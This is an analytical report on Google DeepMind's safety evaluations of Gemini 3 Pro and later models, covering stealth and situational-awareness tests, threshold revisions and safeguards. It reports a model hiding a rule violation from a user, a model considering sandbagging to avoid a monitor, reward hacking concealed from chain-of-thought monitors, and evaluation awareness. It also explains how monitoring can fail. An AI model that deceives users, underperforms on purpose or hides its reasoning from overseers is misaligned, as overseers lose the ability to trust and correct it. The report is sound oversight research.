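The term "user experience" also understates the problem. People who give an agent a long task often depend on its account of what it did. If the relevant circumstances arose in one task in 10,000, and the model deceived the user in half of those cases, it would deceive users 50 times in every million tasks. Most of these deceptions would probably do little damage, but the users affected would have trouble knowing which results to trust.

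Mowshowitz agreed that Gemini 3 posed no catastrophic risk and was not alarmed by the change in scores. But he called the misalignment chapter "strange" and thought Google should rename it. He argued that stealth and situational awareness make a misaligned model more dangerous but are not themselves misalignment. A misaligned model could cause a catastrophe without them, he wrote, and he would expect a bad outcome from a severely misaligned and highly capable model even if it could not hide anything.

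He also thought that Gemini 3 was already misaligned in many ways. He believed it was so strongly optimised for its training objectives that its answers often favoured what users were likely to approve of over the truth. Google's stealth and situational awareness challenges are a useful test of ability, but ability is only one part of the risk. The challenges don't measure this kind of misalignment, so a model could fail all 15 and still be badly misaligned.

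Mowshowitz's claim that catastrophe doesn't require stealth is harder to assess. If a model does harm openly, people have a chance to stop it. That helps if the harm is slow and the model has little access, but it would not have helped much against something as fast as the CrowdStrike update. Google's argument covers only covert harm, so it can't rule out a disaster caused openly.

Other results suggest that such a disaster is unlikely with Gemini 3 Pro. The model failed all the simulated cyberattacks and was inconsistent at complex research sabotage. A model with these limits would probably struggle to cause a catastrophe even if it did not try to hide. This supports Google's verdict, but also Mowshowitz's view that a lack of stealth and situational awareness was not the main reason the risk was low.

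### When a model passes the tests

A safety case based on a model's inability to do something holds only while the model can't do it. Barrett and colleagues pointed out that developers want their models to have situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth, because these make a product more useful. Google was therefore working to improve abilities that the model had to lack for the safety case to hold. The reviewers wanted the safety case to specify what behaviour would invalidate it.

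In April 2026, Google DeepMind changed how version 3.1 of the framework treats these abilities. It kept the Level 1 definition almost word for word but made Level 1 a tracked capability level, a category for abilities that pose a risk of significant but not severe harm. It dropped Level 2 without replacing it.

The new version also adds a rule for deciding whether a model's misalignment risk is acceptable, which version 3 lacked. Once a model reaches the tracked level, Google periodically assesses the remaining risk, including the risk from sensitive uses inside the company, such as automating AI research. Google may consider the model's tendencies, its capabilities and the defences against it. The model is acceptable if safeguards have reduced the risk of significant harm far enough, or if the model is very unlikely to have tendencies that would create a material risk. In either case, Google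 must also judge the model's weights secure enough, unless it decides that the benefits of releasing them openly outweigh the risks.

Under this rule, evidence about a model's tendencies can determine whether its risk is acceptable. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes tests that collect such evidence from Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model gets a coding task that includes an opportunity for sabotage. In one test, it reviews code changes that include an upgrade to a system for detecting scheming. To imitate a misaligned model, some versions give the model a hidden goal, such as winning legal personhood for language models.

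Results like these can depend heavily on the wording of the prompts. A reader who commented on the post pointed to the finding that there was less sabotage when the prompts left out phrases such as "a powerful agentic AI", and asked how much of the result came from such phrases and how much from misalignment. The same doubt applies to reassuring results, since a model that behaves well under one wording might not under another.

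By October 2026, Google could no longer rely on failed tests. Gemini 4 Argon passed 14 of 15 challenges in stealth and situational awareness, while Gemini 3 Pro had solved 4 of 15 eleven months earlier. If four of the challenges were again on stealth and eleven on situational awareness, Argon passed at least three of the four and at least ten of the eleven, so the test results no longer support either half of the second premise, "not *A*, or not *S*".

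This doesn't prove that Argon could cause severe harm. Passing these tests may be weak evidence of top human-level stealth if failing them is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability in real use. But the developer is claiming that the model lacks an ability, so it needs to provide the evidence. It could design harder tests, as Google did for cyberattacks, and its argument would hold again until a model passed those too.

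Otherwise the developer must instead argue that the model is not inclined to scheme, or that monitoring and limits on its access would stop it if it tried. Google DeepMind's report on Argon covers both subjects, with an alignment assessment that looks at "specification gaming, cheating and overreach" and a section on monitoring and prevention. Its assessment of loss-of-control risks is about eleven pages long, with roughly three on the key assumptions.

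Both arguments are harder to make than the one they replace, which is that the model is incapable of serious sabotage. If that is true, the model's goals matter much less. An argument from good behaviour works only if the model behaves in real use as it does in tests, and a model with strong stealth and situational awareness is better able to limit its good behaviour to tests.

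## Did the model know it was being tested, and did it hold back?

Gemini 3 Pro sometimes recognised that it was in an artificial setting, but Google DeepMind found no case of the model doing badly on purpose. The model's scores make widespread underperformance unlikely. Google's search for such cases is weaker evidence, because it depended heavily on the model revealing its intentions in its written reasoning, and Google published little about how thorough the search was.

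### Failing on purpose

Most of Google's verdicts depend on tasks the model failed to complete, such as a simulated cyberattack. A failure usually means that the model lacks an ability, but it could also mean that the model recognised the test and deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. A model might do this if it had learned that developers restrict or retrain models that look dangerous.

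To sandbag, a model has to recognise the test, have a reason to do badly and make its failure look natural. Recognising the test, or evaluation awareness, doesn't by itself spoil a test of ability, since the model may try harder. It is a bigger problem for tests of tendencies, such as whether a model deceives its users, because the model may behave better when it recognises a test.

The misalignment verdict is the most vulnerable to this problem. It relies on Phuong and colleagues' argument, in *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, that a model failing their tests very likely can't scheme successfully. But a model with enough stealth could scheme by failing the tests deliberately without getting caught, and Google would count the failure as evidence that it was harmless. Google therefore needed separate evidence that the failures were genuine.

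### What Google found in the transcripts

In each risk domain, Google spot-checked transcripts, the records of what the model thought or did during a test. It did this partly to catch failures caused by a broken test rather than a weak model. Staff read some transcripts themselves and used Gemini to sort through them faster. When the model had worked as an agent, the automated analysis looked for 12 kinds of failure, including hallucinations, problems with tools and error messages from the test environment.

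Google also ran automated checks for sandbagging in every domain, but it describes manual inspection only for AI research and misalignment. It doesn't say whether its security experts looked for sandbagging in the 13 simulated attacks that the model failed. Those failures decided the verdict on cyber risk, so they warranted a manual search too.

Google DeepMind found some transcripts in which Gemini 3 Pro clearly knew that it was a language model in a synthetic environment. In an easy version of one challenge, the model had to edit its own settings and wrote, "This is likely a test of my ability to modify my own environment". In another challenge, its calculator gave wrong answers, and it reasoned that in environments like this one it was usually best to stick with the provided tool. During a stealth challenge, it noticed that an email it had just sent was dated two hours in the future, guessed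 that this was a flaw in the simulation, and carried on without mentioning it.

The example closest to sandbagging came from a stealth challenge in which the model had a secret goal and would be stopped if a monitor flagged it too often. After two strikes, it considered what it called sandbagging, which meant finishing only its ordinary tasks to avoid being stopped, but it then decided to pursue the secret goal after all. The model was choosing a strategy within the exercise, not hiding an ability from Google, and giving up the secret goal would presumably have lowered its score.

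These observations are compatible with the model's low score on the situational awareness tests, because noticing an artificial setting is easier than using that knowledge to complete a task.

Google also looked briefly at outputs from post-training, the stage that turns a basic language model into a finished product. It found at least one example of evaluation awareness, in which the model suspected that a long conversation was a test of whether it remembered the first instruction. When a task seemed contradictory or impossible, the model sometimes produced emotional outbursts. In one, it wrote that it was losing trust in reality and added a table-flipping emoticon.

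Google warned that models may be more likely to sandbag if they are aware of oversight during training. Training reinforces whatever earns a reward, so a model that can detect oversight could learn to behave differently when it is present.

### How much a clean search proves

The value of finding no sandbagging depends on how many transcripts Google checked and how likely the checks were to recognise it. Suppose a share *s* of transcripts contains sandbagging and a check recognises each case with probability *d*. The chance of finding none in *n* randomly chosen transcripts is

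(1 − *sd*)^*n*.

If the checks recognised every case, finding none in 100 transcripts would mean that the share was below about 3%, at 95% confidence. With 1,000 transcripts, the limit would be 0.3%. If the checks recognised only one case in four, the limit for 100 transcripts would rise to about 12%. If the model never mentioned what it was doing and its mistakes looked natural, *d* would be close to zero, and reading more transcripts would hardly help.

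Google published neither *n* nor *d*. It could have estimated *d* by telling a copy of the model to underperform, mixing those transcripts with ordinary ones, and counting how many of the underperforming ones the checks caught. This would show whether the checks could catch obvious underperformance, but it would not cover a model that had found a subtler way to fail.

The scores are better evidence, at least for cyberattacks. Because one success is enough for credit, a sandbagging model would have to hold back in almost every attempt to lower its score. A model that succeeds half the time when it tries, but holds back in 90% of attempts, would still have a 98% chance of completing a simulated attack at least once in 75 attempts. Sandbagging consistent enough to produce a score of zero out of 13 would appear in nearly every transcript, so even a small sample would include it.

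Gemini 3 Pro also set off the cyber alert, which a model trying to look harmless would be unlikely to do. It could in theory have hidden only its most dangerous skills, but Google found no sign of this.

This reasoning doesn't apply to every test. The manipulation study measured effects across many conversations, so a model could lower the result by holding back in only some of them. Sandbagging could also explain the model's sharp drop on the Oversight Pattern challenge, and Google doesn't say whether its staff read the transcripts from that challenge.

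### Suspicion in ordinary use

The model showed similar suspicion in ordinary use outside Google. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it the day before its release, and it would not accept that the year was 2025. It accused him of using generative AI to fake his evidence. He had forgotten to turn on its search tool, and the model accepted the date once he turned it on.

Alice Blair asked Gemini 3 to edit her newsletter about AI. According to the reasoning summary Google showed her, the model decided to treat the newsletter as fiction set in the future, but it didn't mention this in its reply. She also reported that it often put the chance that it was in a simulated environment above 99%. During a casual coding task, its estimates of the chance that it was being evaluated ranged from 10% to 65%.

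The model did not believe the date because its training data ended before November 2025, which made later events look invented. This is different from suspecting a safety test, although in both cases the model treats a real request as unreal.

Such indiscriminate suspicion threatens Google's tests less than accurate suspicion would. Sandbagging misleads a developer only if the model does badly in tests and well in real use. A model that can't tell the two apart would also hold back when working for customers, who would probably notice. But indiscriminate suspicion is still dangerous, because a model that mistakes real life for a simulation may do things it would avoid if it thought the consequences were real.

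Blair guessed that Google had used too much reinforcement learning on evaluations, so that the model came to expect them everywhere. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and receives rewards for good results. A later experiment, reported in Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, counts against this guess. Researchers gave the basic versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. These models scored very similarly to the finished ones on a range of safety tests, including how often they seemed aware of being evaluated.

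This doesn't quite rule out reinforcement learning as the source of the suspicion. Gemini 3 Pro learned to imitate examples of reasoning from other reasoning models, which could have picked up the suspicion through reinforcement learning and passed it on.

### Readable reasoning and faithful reasoning

The search for sandbagging relied partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. This can reveal things the user doesn't see. In an outside test described in *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, Gemini 3 was running an agent from an official Google tutorial when a tool returned an unexpected response. The model broke an explicit rule and hid this from the user. Its chain of thought showed that it had recognised the rule and a safe way to follow it, and had considered what evaluators could observe.

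Google argued that Gemini 3 Pro's chain of thought could generally be trusted. It used two measures from Emmons and colleagues (2025), which rate whether the reasoning appears comprehensible and whether it appears informative about the model's output. Google DeepMind rated 99.98% of transcripts comprehensible and 99.85% informative, with no drop from the previous generation. Staff also read some examples and published one, a question about how many of five animals are better at swimming than at flying, which gave the model no reason to hide anything.

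Reasoning is readable if a person can follow it, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. A student who copies an answer and then writes a neat derivation has produced readable but unfaithful work. Google's ratings mostly measure readability. The informativeness rating comes closer to measuring faithfulness, but a plausible false explanation could score well on it.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* gives an example from models with public weights. The researchers trained the models on tasks where they could earn a reward by cheating. When training included a penalty for drifting too far from the original model's behaviour, the models learned to cheat while writing clear chains of thought that described solving the task properly.

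Google supported its ratings by arguing that its training of Gemini 3 Pro did little to reward reasoning that looked good but hid its real meaning. During reinforcement learning, Google penalised long reasoning to make the model more efficient, but it calculated the other rewards without looking at the reasoning, "with some minor exceptions".

Google believes that the reasoning is accurate, but only claims this "for tasks where reasoning is necessary", citing another 2025 paper by Emmons and colleagues. If a model can't do a task without writing out the steps, those steps must contain much of the work and are hard to leave out. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, credited Google DeepMind's safety team with helping to move the field away from the belief that chains of thought are often unfaithful.

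The condition makes sense for a complicated attack, which a model would probably have to plan in writing. Sandbagging may require much less thought, since a model can give up early or make a careless mistake without writing a plan. Its chain of thought is therefore better evidence that it isn't planning an attack than that it is trying its best.

### When training affects what the model writes

Google acknowledged that readable reasoning may be fragile, citing a position paper by Korbak and colleagues (2025). Constantin (2026) writes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the paper asked developers to report how well people can monitor their models' reasoning. The Gemini 3 Pro addendum was a first step toward such reporting.

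Developers can lose this source of evidence by punishing a model for what it writes. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers found that a monitor could be far better at catching cheating when it read a model's reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions and outputs. They then made the monitor's judgement part of the training reward. A little of this training improved the model's behaviour, but with too much, the model kept cheating and hid its intentions.

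Google later found a similar effect in one of its own training runs, described in Google DeepMind's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon (quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model, and its training put direct pressure on the model's reasoning. During the run, the frequency of words related to reward hacking fell by 61%, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

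The 61% measures a drop in vocabulary, not in the number of hacks the model discussed openly. As a rough illustration, suppose the number of hacks also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126. Silent hacks would then have quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The model would still have mentioned most of its hacks.

In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning hacking about as often as before. This suggests the pressure on its reasoning caused the change, though two runs are limited evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere.

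These results make Google's "minor exceptions" for Gemini 3 Pro more important than they sound. Google didn't explain what the exceptions were or how much of the training they affected. Developers can also expose a model's reasoning to the training signal by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic did this in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview.

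If Gemini 3 Pro had mentioned sandbagging as often as the model in Google's small run mentioned hacking at the end, the checks could have caught at most 64% of cases. Finding no sandbagging in 100 transcripts would then put the share with sandbagging below about 5%, not much worse than the 3% if the checks caught every case. The main danger is a model that consistently fails to mention one kind of behaviour, because a larger sample wouldn't reveal it.

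A later Gemini model had an ability that could make such silence easier. In October 2026, Cheng reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro controlled its chain of thought better than any current model on a benchmark called CoTControl. Nobody could have run CoTControl on Gemini 3 Pro at its launch, because the benchmark didn't exist until after Gemini 3.1 Pro came out three months later.

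## Did Gemini 3 Pro pass because the thresholds had changed?

Google DeepMind rewrote its critical levels in September 2025, eight weeks before it released Gemini 3 Pro. The new rules probably help explain why the model did not set off the CBRN alert, which Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had set off in August. They are less likely to explain the cyber verdict, although critics have focused on it. An assessment of Gemini 3 Pro under the old rules would have settled both questions, but Google has not published one.

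### What Google rewrote

The table compares the definitions in Versions 2.0 and 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (both 2025).

| Critical level | Version 2 (February 2025) | Version 3 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift | Can "significantly assist a low-resourced actor", bringing "a substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event" | Gives uplift to "low to medium resourced actors", with "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
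| Cyber uplift | Significant help with high-impact attacks, with "cost/resource reductions of an order of magnitude or more" | Enough uplift in high-impact attacks for "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Cyber autonomy | Can "drastically reduce the cost" of complete attacks on poorly defended organisations | No such level |
| AI research: acceleration | "Can or has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | "Has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates |
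| AI research: automation | Can automate the whole AI research pipeline at a competitive cost | Can automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost |

The CBRN and cyber definitions used to describe what an attacker could do with the model, and now describe how much harm would result. A developer can try to estimate whether a model cuts costs tenfold, but Google has never put a number on "severe scale".

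Some of the changes made the levels easier to reach. The CBRN level now covers people with medium resources as well as those with low resources, and Gemini 3 Pro was more useful to trained people than to untrained ones.

Google also changed the baseline for cyberattacks, from the AI tools of 2024 in version 2 to no generative AI in version 3. Suppose an attack costs $1 million without AI and $800,000 with 2024 tools. To reach the old level, a new model would have to cut the cost to $80,000. Under the new definition, Google counts all savings from the original $1 million, including the $200,000 that the 2024 tools already saved.

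Other changes made the levels harder to reach. Version 2 had a separate level for models that could cheaply attack organisations with weak security. Since September 2025, a model that can break into small businesses by itself has reached a critical level only if the damage would add up to severe harm.

Google also narrowed the acceleration level by deleting "can", so that it covered only actual use. In August, Google's verdict on whether Deep Think had reached this level was "likely no". In November, its verdict on Gemini 3 Pro was "no", although that model scored higher on average on the same research benchmark (1.04, compared with 0.96). The new wording may not explain the firmer verdict, since Google still based its argument on the model's capabilities.

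### Is severe harm a higher bar than a tenfold saving?

It depends on how attackers respond to lower costs. Suppose high-impact attacks cause harm *H* each year, a model cuts the cost of an attack to a fraction *f* of what it was, and the number of attacks rises in inverse proportion to the cost. The added harm is then

*H* × (1/*f* − 1).

If *H* is $5 billion, a tenfold saving adds $45 billion of harm a year, and a 20% saving adds $1.25 billion. If "severe" meant $1 billion, a model would reach the new level by cutting costs 17%, far less than the old requirement.

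A tenfold saving might also add little harm, if few people want to carry out such attacks or if defenders use AI to improve their own security. Google had suggested in framework version 2 that better defences might offset some of the danger. A model that made attacks ten times cheaper would still have reached the old level, but under the new definition Google can take the better defences into account and conclude that the model falls short.

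The new cyber definition replaces a quantity that Google could estimate from its tests with one that also depends on how criminals, governments and defenders behave, so it isn't simply looser than the old one. The new quantity is closer to what the public cares about, but it gives Google more room for judgement.

### The CBRN alert disappears

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off the CBRN alert under version 2, mainly because of a red-teaming exercise. Eight experts from Google and seven from outside worked through what an attacker with few resources would have to do. They then estimated how much the model would improve a motivated attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save.

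Their estimates of the chance of success without the model varied, but Google DeepMind says they thought the model gave "substantial uplift in some parts of the harm journey" compared with web searches. Deep Think also often answered open-ended questions in more detail than earlier models did. It did not consistently get an attacker through all the most difficult steps, and outside testers found occasional errors that only an expert would notice.

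Google could not tell at first whether Deep Think had reached the critical level, but by November it had decided that the model had not. It published none of the analysis behind this decision and did not say which definition it had used. If it used the new one, the revision may have helped clear Deep Think as well.

The change in alert status is harder to explain by the models' abilities. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on practical biology questions and about as well on virology. Yet Google's experts found only minimal uplift, whereas the August group had found substantial uplift in some stages. Gemini 3 Pro may have been less helpful in these exercises, or the two groups may have judged similar answers differently.

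Google's account suggests that Gemini 3 Pro passed because the rules had changed. Google DeepMind wrote that version 3 is "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm" and that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold under it. Google did not quite say that the model would have met the old threshold, but it would have had little reason to mention the recalibration if the change had made no difference.

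In August, Google based the alert on the model having enough technical knowledge in certain scenarios and stages. Under version 3, Google gives more weight to whether that knowledge would lead to severe harm. A model can know a lot and still not help an attacker through the hardest step, so the same answers could set off the old alert but not the new one.

Google had good reasons for this change. In February, it had described its critical levels as conservative and said it was unclear how far they would translate into real harm. It had also listed more precise risk modelling as future work, so it had been planning to revise the levels well before Gemini 3 Pro's release. The wet-lab trial, whose preliminary results Google had by November, also found that AI models helped beginners less than experts had predicted.

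But the change may also make the alert less useful. An early warning is most useful when it doesn't depend on the judgement it is supposed to prompt. If Google estimates real-world harm to decide whether a model has met the alert threshold, an error in that highly uncertain estimate could affect both the alert and the final verdict.

### The charge of moved goalposts

Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights organisation, has accused Google of a problem of this kind, but in cybersecurity. Two of its board members, Watchorn and Frederiksen, used Gemini 3 Pro as an example of why governments shouldn't rely on companies' voluntary safety rules. Their argument goes like this:

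1. Google changed the definition of the cyber level from a reduction in costs to severe harm.
2. Google also introduced a harder set of challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them.
3. Under the old framework, the model "may have reached" the critical level.
4. Google may therefore have placed a model below the level that it would earlier have placed above it, although the model had not become safer.
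5. Because Google controls the definitions and the tests, outsiders can't distinguish a real improvement in safety from a reclassification.

The first two claims are true. But Watchorn and Frederiksen link the harder challenges to the new framework, while Google says it developed them because it expected the old ones to become too easy. Google also kept using the old challenges for the alert, which Gemini 3 Pro met.

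The third claim matters most, but "may have reached" means only that nobody has ruled it out. To reach the old level, Gemini 3 Pro would have had to make major attacks ten times cheaper than they were with 2024 tools. By Google's cost estimates, AI would have to take over nearly every phase of an attack to save that much. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13 simulated attacks, so it probably couldn't do this. However, a skilled person working with the model might have saved much more than it could by itself.

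The best evidence for the charge, which Watchorn and Frederiksen don't mention, is that Google changed its argument between August and November. In August, it justified its verdict on Deep Think by pointing out that the model struggled with the harder challenges, which Google called "representative of real-world scenarios". Deep Think had solved 4 of the 12 hard single-skill challenges. By November, Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11, so Google could no longer use that argument. It relied instead on a new set of challenges, which it called more realistic.

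A developer has to replace a test once its models can pass it, though the change looks bad in this case. Google had never said that solving the 12 challenges would put a model at the critical level, and the new set better tested whether a model could carry out a whole attack.

Google could have made the change easier to trust by keeping one of its older tests. Until August, it had also used 13 hard challenges from Hack The Box, a website where people practise hacking, but it dropped them because they added little to its main benchmark. These challenges could not have ruled out the uplift level, since they don't cover every way a model might help a person. But Deep Think had solved only three, which left plenty of room to measure progress, and a score for Gemini 3 Pro would have given readers a comparison that did not depend on the new test.

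Google may be able to settle the third claim with a single figure. According to its November report, the cyber tests are meant to estimate how much attackers could expect the model to reduce their costs on average. If the estimate was well below tenfold, Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the old level, and the third claim is wrong.

The fourth claim depends on the third. In the public record, the classification for cyber uplift did not change. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro all met the alert threshold, and Google placed all three below the critical level. CBRN would have been a better example for Watchorn and Frederiksen, because the alert status did change there and Google linked the change to its new framework. Google's final position was still that neither Deep Think nor Gemini 3 Pro had reached the critical CBRN level.

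The table shows what changed in each domain.

| | CBRN | Cyber uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the critical level | Rewritten | Rewritten |
| Alert threshold | Unpublished, but Google links the new result to a recalibration | Unpublished, with no stated change |
| Main evidence for the verdict | Expert judgement, later with early results from a laboratory trial | Single-skill challenges, later joined by simulated attacks |
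| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Alert met, critical level not ruled out at first | Alert met, critical level not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Alert not met, critical level not reached | Alert met, critical level not reached |

The fifth claim is largely right, even if Gemini 3 Pro was well below the old cyber level. Google did not publish the old or new alert thresholds, or the width of its safety margin. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how much the revision mattered or tell whether the margin is large enough to make up for the change in definitions.

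Google could have settled this simply by assessing Gemini 3 Pro under both versions of the framework. Statisticians often do something similar when they change how they measure unemployment, publishing figures under both methods for a while so that people can see how much of a change comes from the new method. If Gemini 3 Pro had passed under both versions, the new thresholds could not have been the reason it passed. Readers would have known which change Google needed to justify if the model had passed only under the new version.

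Watchorn and Frederiksen also argue that a company may find it easier to revise its rules than to delay an important product, but they accept that Google may have acted in good faith. The eight weeks between the revision and the launch are suspicious only if Google already knew how Gemini 3 Pro would perform, and Google has not said when it got its first results.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI classed their models

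In the summer of 2025, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all treated their strongest models as possibly dangerous in biology. Google was unsure whether Deep Think was dangerous in this way, and Anthropic had applied its "ASL-3" protections to Claude Opus 4 because of similar doubts. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) bases this decision on tests that included expert red-teaming, attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders, and trials of how much the model helped people plan how to acquire biological weapons.

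OpenAI made a similar choice for GPT-5. It treated the model as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a November comparison of AI companies' safety tests. By then, Anthropic was also testing for its next level, at which a model could substantially speed up advanced or state-scale biological research.

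Google therefore moved in the opposite direction from its two main competitors when it placed Gemini 3 Pro below the alert threshold.

The companies were answering different questions, so this doesn't show that Google was wrong. Anthropic asked whether it could confidently rule out real help to people with basic training, while Google asked whether such help would add severe expected harm. A model that helped a science graduate with a few steps could require protections under Anthropic's rule but not under Google's.

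The competitors' labels are also weak evidence of real danger. Anthropic called its decision precautionary, and Claude Opus 4 was among the models that gave beginners only modest help in the wet-lab trial. If that result is a good guide, Anthropic's label reflected uncertainty about the model more than a proven ability to help beginners.

The companies may have differed less in practice than in their labels, because Google kept CBRN safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution. But Google could have weakened those safeguards without breaking its own acceptance rule.

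### A new tier in April 2026

Google partly closed this gap five months later, when Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) introduced tracked capability levels (TCLs) for risks of "significant but not severe" harm. A model reaches the CBRN tracked level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of attacks on that smaller scale.

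A tracked level marks a danger that Google has to deal with now, unlike an alert threshold. If a model reaches the CBRN tracked level, Google must judge that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model to the general public. It needs a full safety case only for a model at a critical level.

Under this rule, Google might have had to keep safeguards on a model like Deep Think, which gave substantial help with some stages of an attack, even after deciding that it was below the critical level. It is unclear whether Deep Think or Gemini 3 Pro would have reached the tracked level, because Google hasn't said where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. A team member at the research organisation GovAI welcomed the new tier in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* but criticised this omission, and noted that the framework still relied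 on Google's internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

Google created no tracked level for cyberattacks. For a model that helps with cyberattacks but falls short of severe harm, the alert threshold is still the only one below the critical level, as it was for Gemini 3 Pro. But Google raised the security it recommends for models that reach a critical level for CBRN, cyber or manipulation. The new standard, Security Level 2+, adds protection against insiders and well-resourced groups other than governments.

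Version 3.1 also gives critics a new reason to worry that Google will relax thresholds once models meet them. In versions 2 and 3, Google said it might adjust an alert threshold if AI was progressing too fast for the safety buffer to be adequate. In version 3.1, it may also update the threshold after a model has met it, if the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable. Such an update would probably raise the threshold.

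This can be sensible, because an alert that every new model sets off gives Google very little information. The cyber alert had been going off since Gemini 2.5 Pro. But if Google raises a threshold without publishing the old and new values, outsiders will see only that the alert has stopped, and could wrongly conclude that the new model is less dangerous.

Google also loosened its promise in version 3 to update the framework at least once a year. In version 3.1, it promises only to review the framework that often. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 23 September that version 3.1 was still the newest edition Google DeepMind listed, a year after version 3 came out.

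Google did not change the definitions of the critical levels for CBRN and cyber in version 3.1. In October 2026, the company said it could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached the critical level for biology. Unless Google revised the framework again in the weeks before that statement, it was using the same definition as for Gemini 3 Pro, so the different verdict must have come from the model's abilities, the tests or Google's judgement.

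## What did the cyber alert oblige Google to do?

The alert obliged Google to assess how close Gemini 3 Pro was to the critical level for cyberattacks and to draw up a response plan. Google did not have to add any particular safeguard, prove that its safeguards worked or publish the plan. It nonetheless included safeguards against cyber and CBRN misuse when it launched the model, and judged that the cyber safeguards substantially reduced the risk. It published no figures for this, and independent tests are too indirect to confirm or refute it.

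### From an alert to a critical level

Gemini 3 Pro met the alert threshold by solving 11 of 12 hard hacking exercises. In version 3 of the framework, Google DeepMind expects most response plans to focus on safeguards. But if a model is still "quite distant" from the critical level, the plan may involve extra tests to show when stronger safeguards are needed. How much Google has to do therefore depends on its own estimate of how far the model is from that level.

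Google placed the model below the critical level but did not say how far below. It published no response plan, only a commitment to keep its safeguards in place. The framework doesn't require publication, although Google DeepMind says on its website that its safety reports contain its full evaluation results and mitigation plans.

Google would have needed an approved safety case before release if the model had reached the critical level, but the framework has no such rule for a model that has only set off an alert. Helen King of Google DeepMind told Axios in July 2026 that Google would not launch a model that was reaching a critical level without appropriate safeguards.

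The framework also says that a safety case might include, for example, test results showing that the model refuses harmful requests and resists jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around its safeguards. Google may also consider how likely people are to attempt misuse, how widely it will release the model, and what other public models can do. If a rival's model is equally dangerous and has weaker safeguards, Google can argue that its own release adds little risk. This may be true of a single release, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

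Google also recommends a level of security for the model's weights at each critical level for misuse and AI research, because someone who steals the weights may be able to remove the safeguards. For both cyber and CBRN, it recommends security level 2. It accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks, but expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage from a theft. For CBRN, it argues that the people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be able to steal it. Someone more capable could still steal the weights and leak them, which Google warns could be highly damaging.

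### What Google said it had in place

Google described its safeguards for cyber and CBRN misuse together, in less than two pages. The table separates the measures Google said it was using from those it said its guardrails "may include".

| Safeguard | Google's wording | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Filters that guide the model's response to certain queries | May be included | None |
| Fine-tuning to follow safety guidelines | May be included | None |
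| Filtering and processing of inputs | May be included | None |
| Measures to make the guardrails harder to get around | In use, but not named | None |
| Defences against prompt injection | In use, with a list of components | None |
| Red-teaming of the safeguards by Google and outsiders | Continuous | None |
| Protection of the model's weights | In use, with a list of measures | No security level stated |

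Google said it had deployed "multiple guardrails", but readers can't tell which of the first three measures Gemini 3 Pro had, or whether it had the same ones for cyber as for CBRN. Google may have been vague to avoid helping attackers, but confirming that a model has an input filter would help them very little, since they would expect one.

Google was most specific about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email to hijack a model that reads it. Its defences include classifiers that look for such instructions, the removal of suspicious links, and requests for the user's confirmation. These mainly protect users from other people and do much less to stop a user who wants help with an attack.

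The framework's examples of safeguards for a model at a critical level include account moderation and user verification. Google mentioned neither for Gemini 3 Pro. It may have used them, but a reader cannot tell whether someone who repeatedly asked for help with an attack would have lost access.

The measures protecting the weights closely resemble the framework's examples for security level 2. Both include access management, physical security, endpoint security (protecting staff computers) and threat detection. Gemini 3 Pro had not reached a critical level, so Google did not have to meet level 2 or say whether it had done so.

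The alert made little visible difference. Google described the same safeguards for cyber and CBRN and called them precautionary in both domains, even though CBRN had not triggered an alert. Google may have done more for cyber in private, such as testing later versions more often, but it published no evidence of this.

### Concrete help and textbook knowledge

The safeguards are meant to stop answers that help with an attack "in a concrete way". The model may still give answers that are abstract, generic or easy to find in a textbook, and it may help with education, research and defence. In cybersecurity, for example, it can analyse known public exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) and discuss how to write secure code. It can also answer general questions about attacking systems if the questions don't target a specific organisation and the information is easy to find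 online.

This is a sensible compromise for a public product. Security staff have to understand attacks to prevent them, and Google often can't tell from a question whether a student, a defender or a criminal is asking. A model that refused every question about hacking would be useless to students and defenders and would barely hinder criminals, who could look up the basics elsewhere.

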